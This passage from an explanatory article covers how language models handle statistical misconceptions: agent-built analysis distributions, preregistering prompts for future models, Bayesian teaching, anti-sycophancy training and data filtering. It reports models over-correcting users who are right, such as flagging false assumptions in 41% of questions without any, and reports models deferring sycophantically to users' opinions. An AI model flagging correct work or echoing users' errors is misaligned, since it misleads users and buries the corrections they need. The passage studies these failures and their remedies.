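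They then placed the human researchers' published analyses in this distribution. If those analyses had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant published analyses, 40% did. Significant results naturally lie nearer the extremes, so the fair comparison for the 40% is with the agents' own significant analyses, 16.7% of which had an m-value below 0.05.

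Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods that agents seldom try, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents used. The best analysis of a question may well be an unusual one. Rebuilding the distribution with Codex instead of Claude Code gave nearly the same classifications, but both agents could miss the same methods. People could also misread m-values as they do p-values. An m-value of 0.03 does not mean that the claim has a 3% chance of being true.

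### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect data, so they can't adjust it to get the result they want. This protection fails when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling thousands of texts, because researchers can try many prompts in private and then register the one that gave the result they wanted.

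Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this:

1. Develop the prompts and settings on current models.
2. Register them, together with the statistical analysis and precise criteria for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a developer releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first one.

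Outside researchers cannot tune a prompt to a model that only its developer can run. To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chat assistants were public. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days with no diet in between. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and checked whether each false effect reappeared on the next model.

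| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in about 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False effects among all usable runs | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False effects that reappeared on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The protocol would have blocked about 73% of the false effects in each task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Six of seven false effects did not reappear on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

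The 73% should be read with care in the diary task, where a set-up that had just produced a false effect was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model (27% against 24%). Most of these effects were therefore probably due to chance. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would give at least 53 correct answers about 31% of the time. With 100 answers, a one-sided test requires 59% for significance at the 0.05 level. Only two runs reached that, and neither set-up did so again on the next model. The protocol still removes the advantage of searching, but a journal would have accepted few of the false effects in this test. In the peer reviews, set-ups that had worked once were about twice as likely as others to work again, so some tricks carry over.

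The protocol adds little delay, with a median wait of about ten days for the next eligible model. It also does little to hide real effects, since a simulated real effect in the diaries was about as likely to reappear on the next model as in a repeat with the same one. However, researchers could secretly register many set-ups and report whichever succeeds. On 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers about the diaries, at least one of the 11 set-ups produced a false effect. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries can block near-duplicates and make registrations public.

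These steps don't help if the model misreads the result. They also wouldn't stop a future agent from searching through a data set on its own, as Kucharski's did, unless the registered plan limits which analyses the agent may run.

### Changing the model

Developers can train a model to update its estimates properly. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which an assistant learns a traveller's preferences from their flight choices. They trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule to the choices so far. This worked better than training on the traveller's true preferences, perhaps because the evidence early in a conversation supports only an uncertain guess. The improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping, which the training had not covered.

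That is real transfer, but between similar tasks. Combining evidence is a different ability from describing a p-value, so a model could do it well and still tell users that 5% of significant findings are false. Researchers could test whether such training also helps with misconceptions by having a model judge Greenland and colleagues' false statements, mixed with true ones, before and after the training.

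Training against sycophancy aims to reduce the user's influence on a model's answers. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) generated examples in which a user's stated opinion about a claim has no bearing on whether the claim is true. After training on these examples, models followed users' opinions less often on new prompts. The researchers had to remove claims that the model could not judge correctly on its own, because a model can't learn to prefer its own knowledge over a user's opinion if it lacks that knowledge.

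The training should help a model that correctly rejects the 97% reading when asked directly to keep rejecting it when a user insists. But if the model wrongly accepts that rejecting the null hypothesis reveals the probability of being wrong, the same training could make it stick to that error when a user correctly objects.

A more direct remedy is to change the text models learn from. In the toy example, 60 of 100 web pages define the p-value wrongly. If a developer removed half of the wrong pages, 30 of the remaining 70 would be wrong, or 43%, and a model that always gives the most likely answer would switch from always wrong to always right. But a crude filter could also delete half of the 40 correct pages because they quote the error to refute it. Then 30 of the remaining 50 pages would be wrong, which is 60% again.

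Filtering is even less practical for errors of habit. Most of the psychology articles that Murphy and colleagues examined treat a non-significant result as no effect, and developers are unlikely to discard most of a discipline's papers. They could add correctly worded examples instead, but it is unclear whether a modest number would outweigh so many papers.

### What developers say models should do

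OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company says models need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's values include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

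Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model should consider what the user might want after learning something new, noticing a missed consequence or thinking for longer. The model should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. The passage's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, not one who has made a factual error. But the same reasoning suggests that if the researcher wants to put "a 97% chance of working" in an abstract, the model should point out the mistake openly and not silently reword the sentence. An earlier version of the Spec was meant to have ChatGPT politely correct an incorrect statement in a question.

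The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives similar guidance. It says Claude should volunteer information a user would want and avoid flattery, needless caveats and unrequested lectures. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's reliance on principles and rules.

These are aims rather than measured results, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the company's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. A general honesty score would not show whether a model corrects a misread p-value, so such tests would need to include statistical examples.

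### The cost of overcorrection

Every remedy that makes a model quicker to object also makes it likelier to object to users who are right. How much this matters depends on a base rate, namely how many users are wrong. With the warning that Zhu and colleagues added to their prompts about cancer, models caught up to 80% of false assumptions but also reported one in 41% of the questions that had none. Suppose a statistical assistant did the same with 1,000 questions:

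| Questions containing an error | Errors corrected | Correct users "corrected" | Share of corrections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 369 | 82% |
| 500 | 400 | 205 | 34% |

If only one user in ten were mistaken, most of the corrections would be wrong, and users would have good reason to ignore them all, including the 80 they need.

Correct statements can closely resemble fallacies. It is wrong to say "p = 0.03, so the drug has a 97% chance of working", but "p = 0.03, and with a flat prior there is a 98.5% chance that the drug is better than the placebo" is correct by the formula that McShane and colleagues' drug question relies on. A model that objects whenever somebody attaches a probability to a hypothesis would "correct" both statements. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did something similar when they harshly rated a person who used a base rate about men and women.

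A model doesn't need to explain the problem with every disputed phrase. "We are 95% confident that the effect lies between 2 and 9 points" is a textbook phrase that experts dispute, but if the user who writes it is asking how to draw the graph, a paragraph on repeated sampling will get in the way. The model should correct the 97% explicitly, because it is a false number that readers might act on and people often overlook gentle corrections. A sentence or two is enough before the model helps with the abstract.

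Developers can measure both kinds of failure by testing models on matched pairs of true and false statements, such as the two about p = 0.03. A model has distinguished between the two only if it corrects the false statement without also objecting to the true one.
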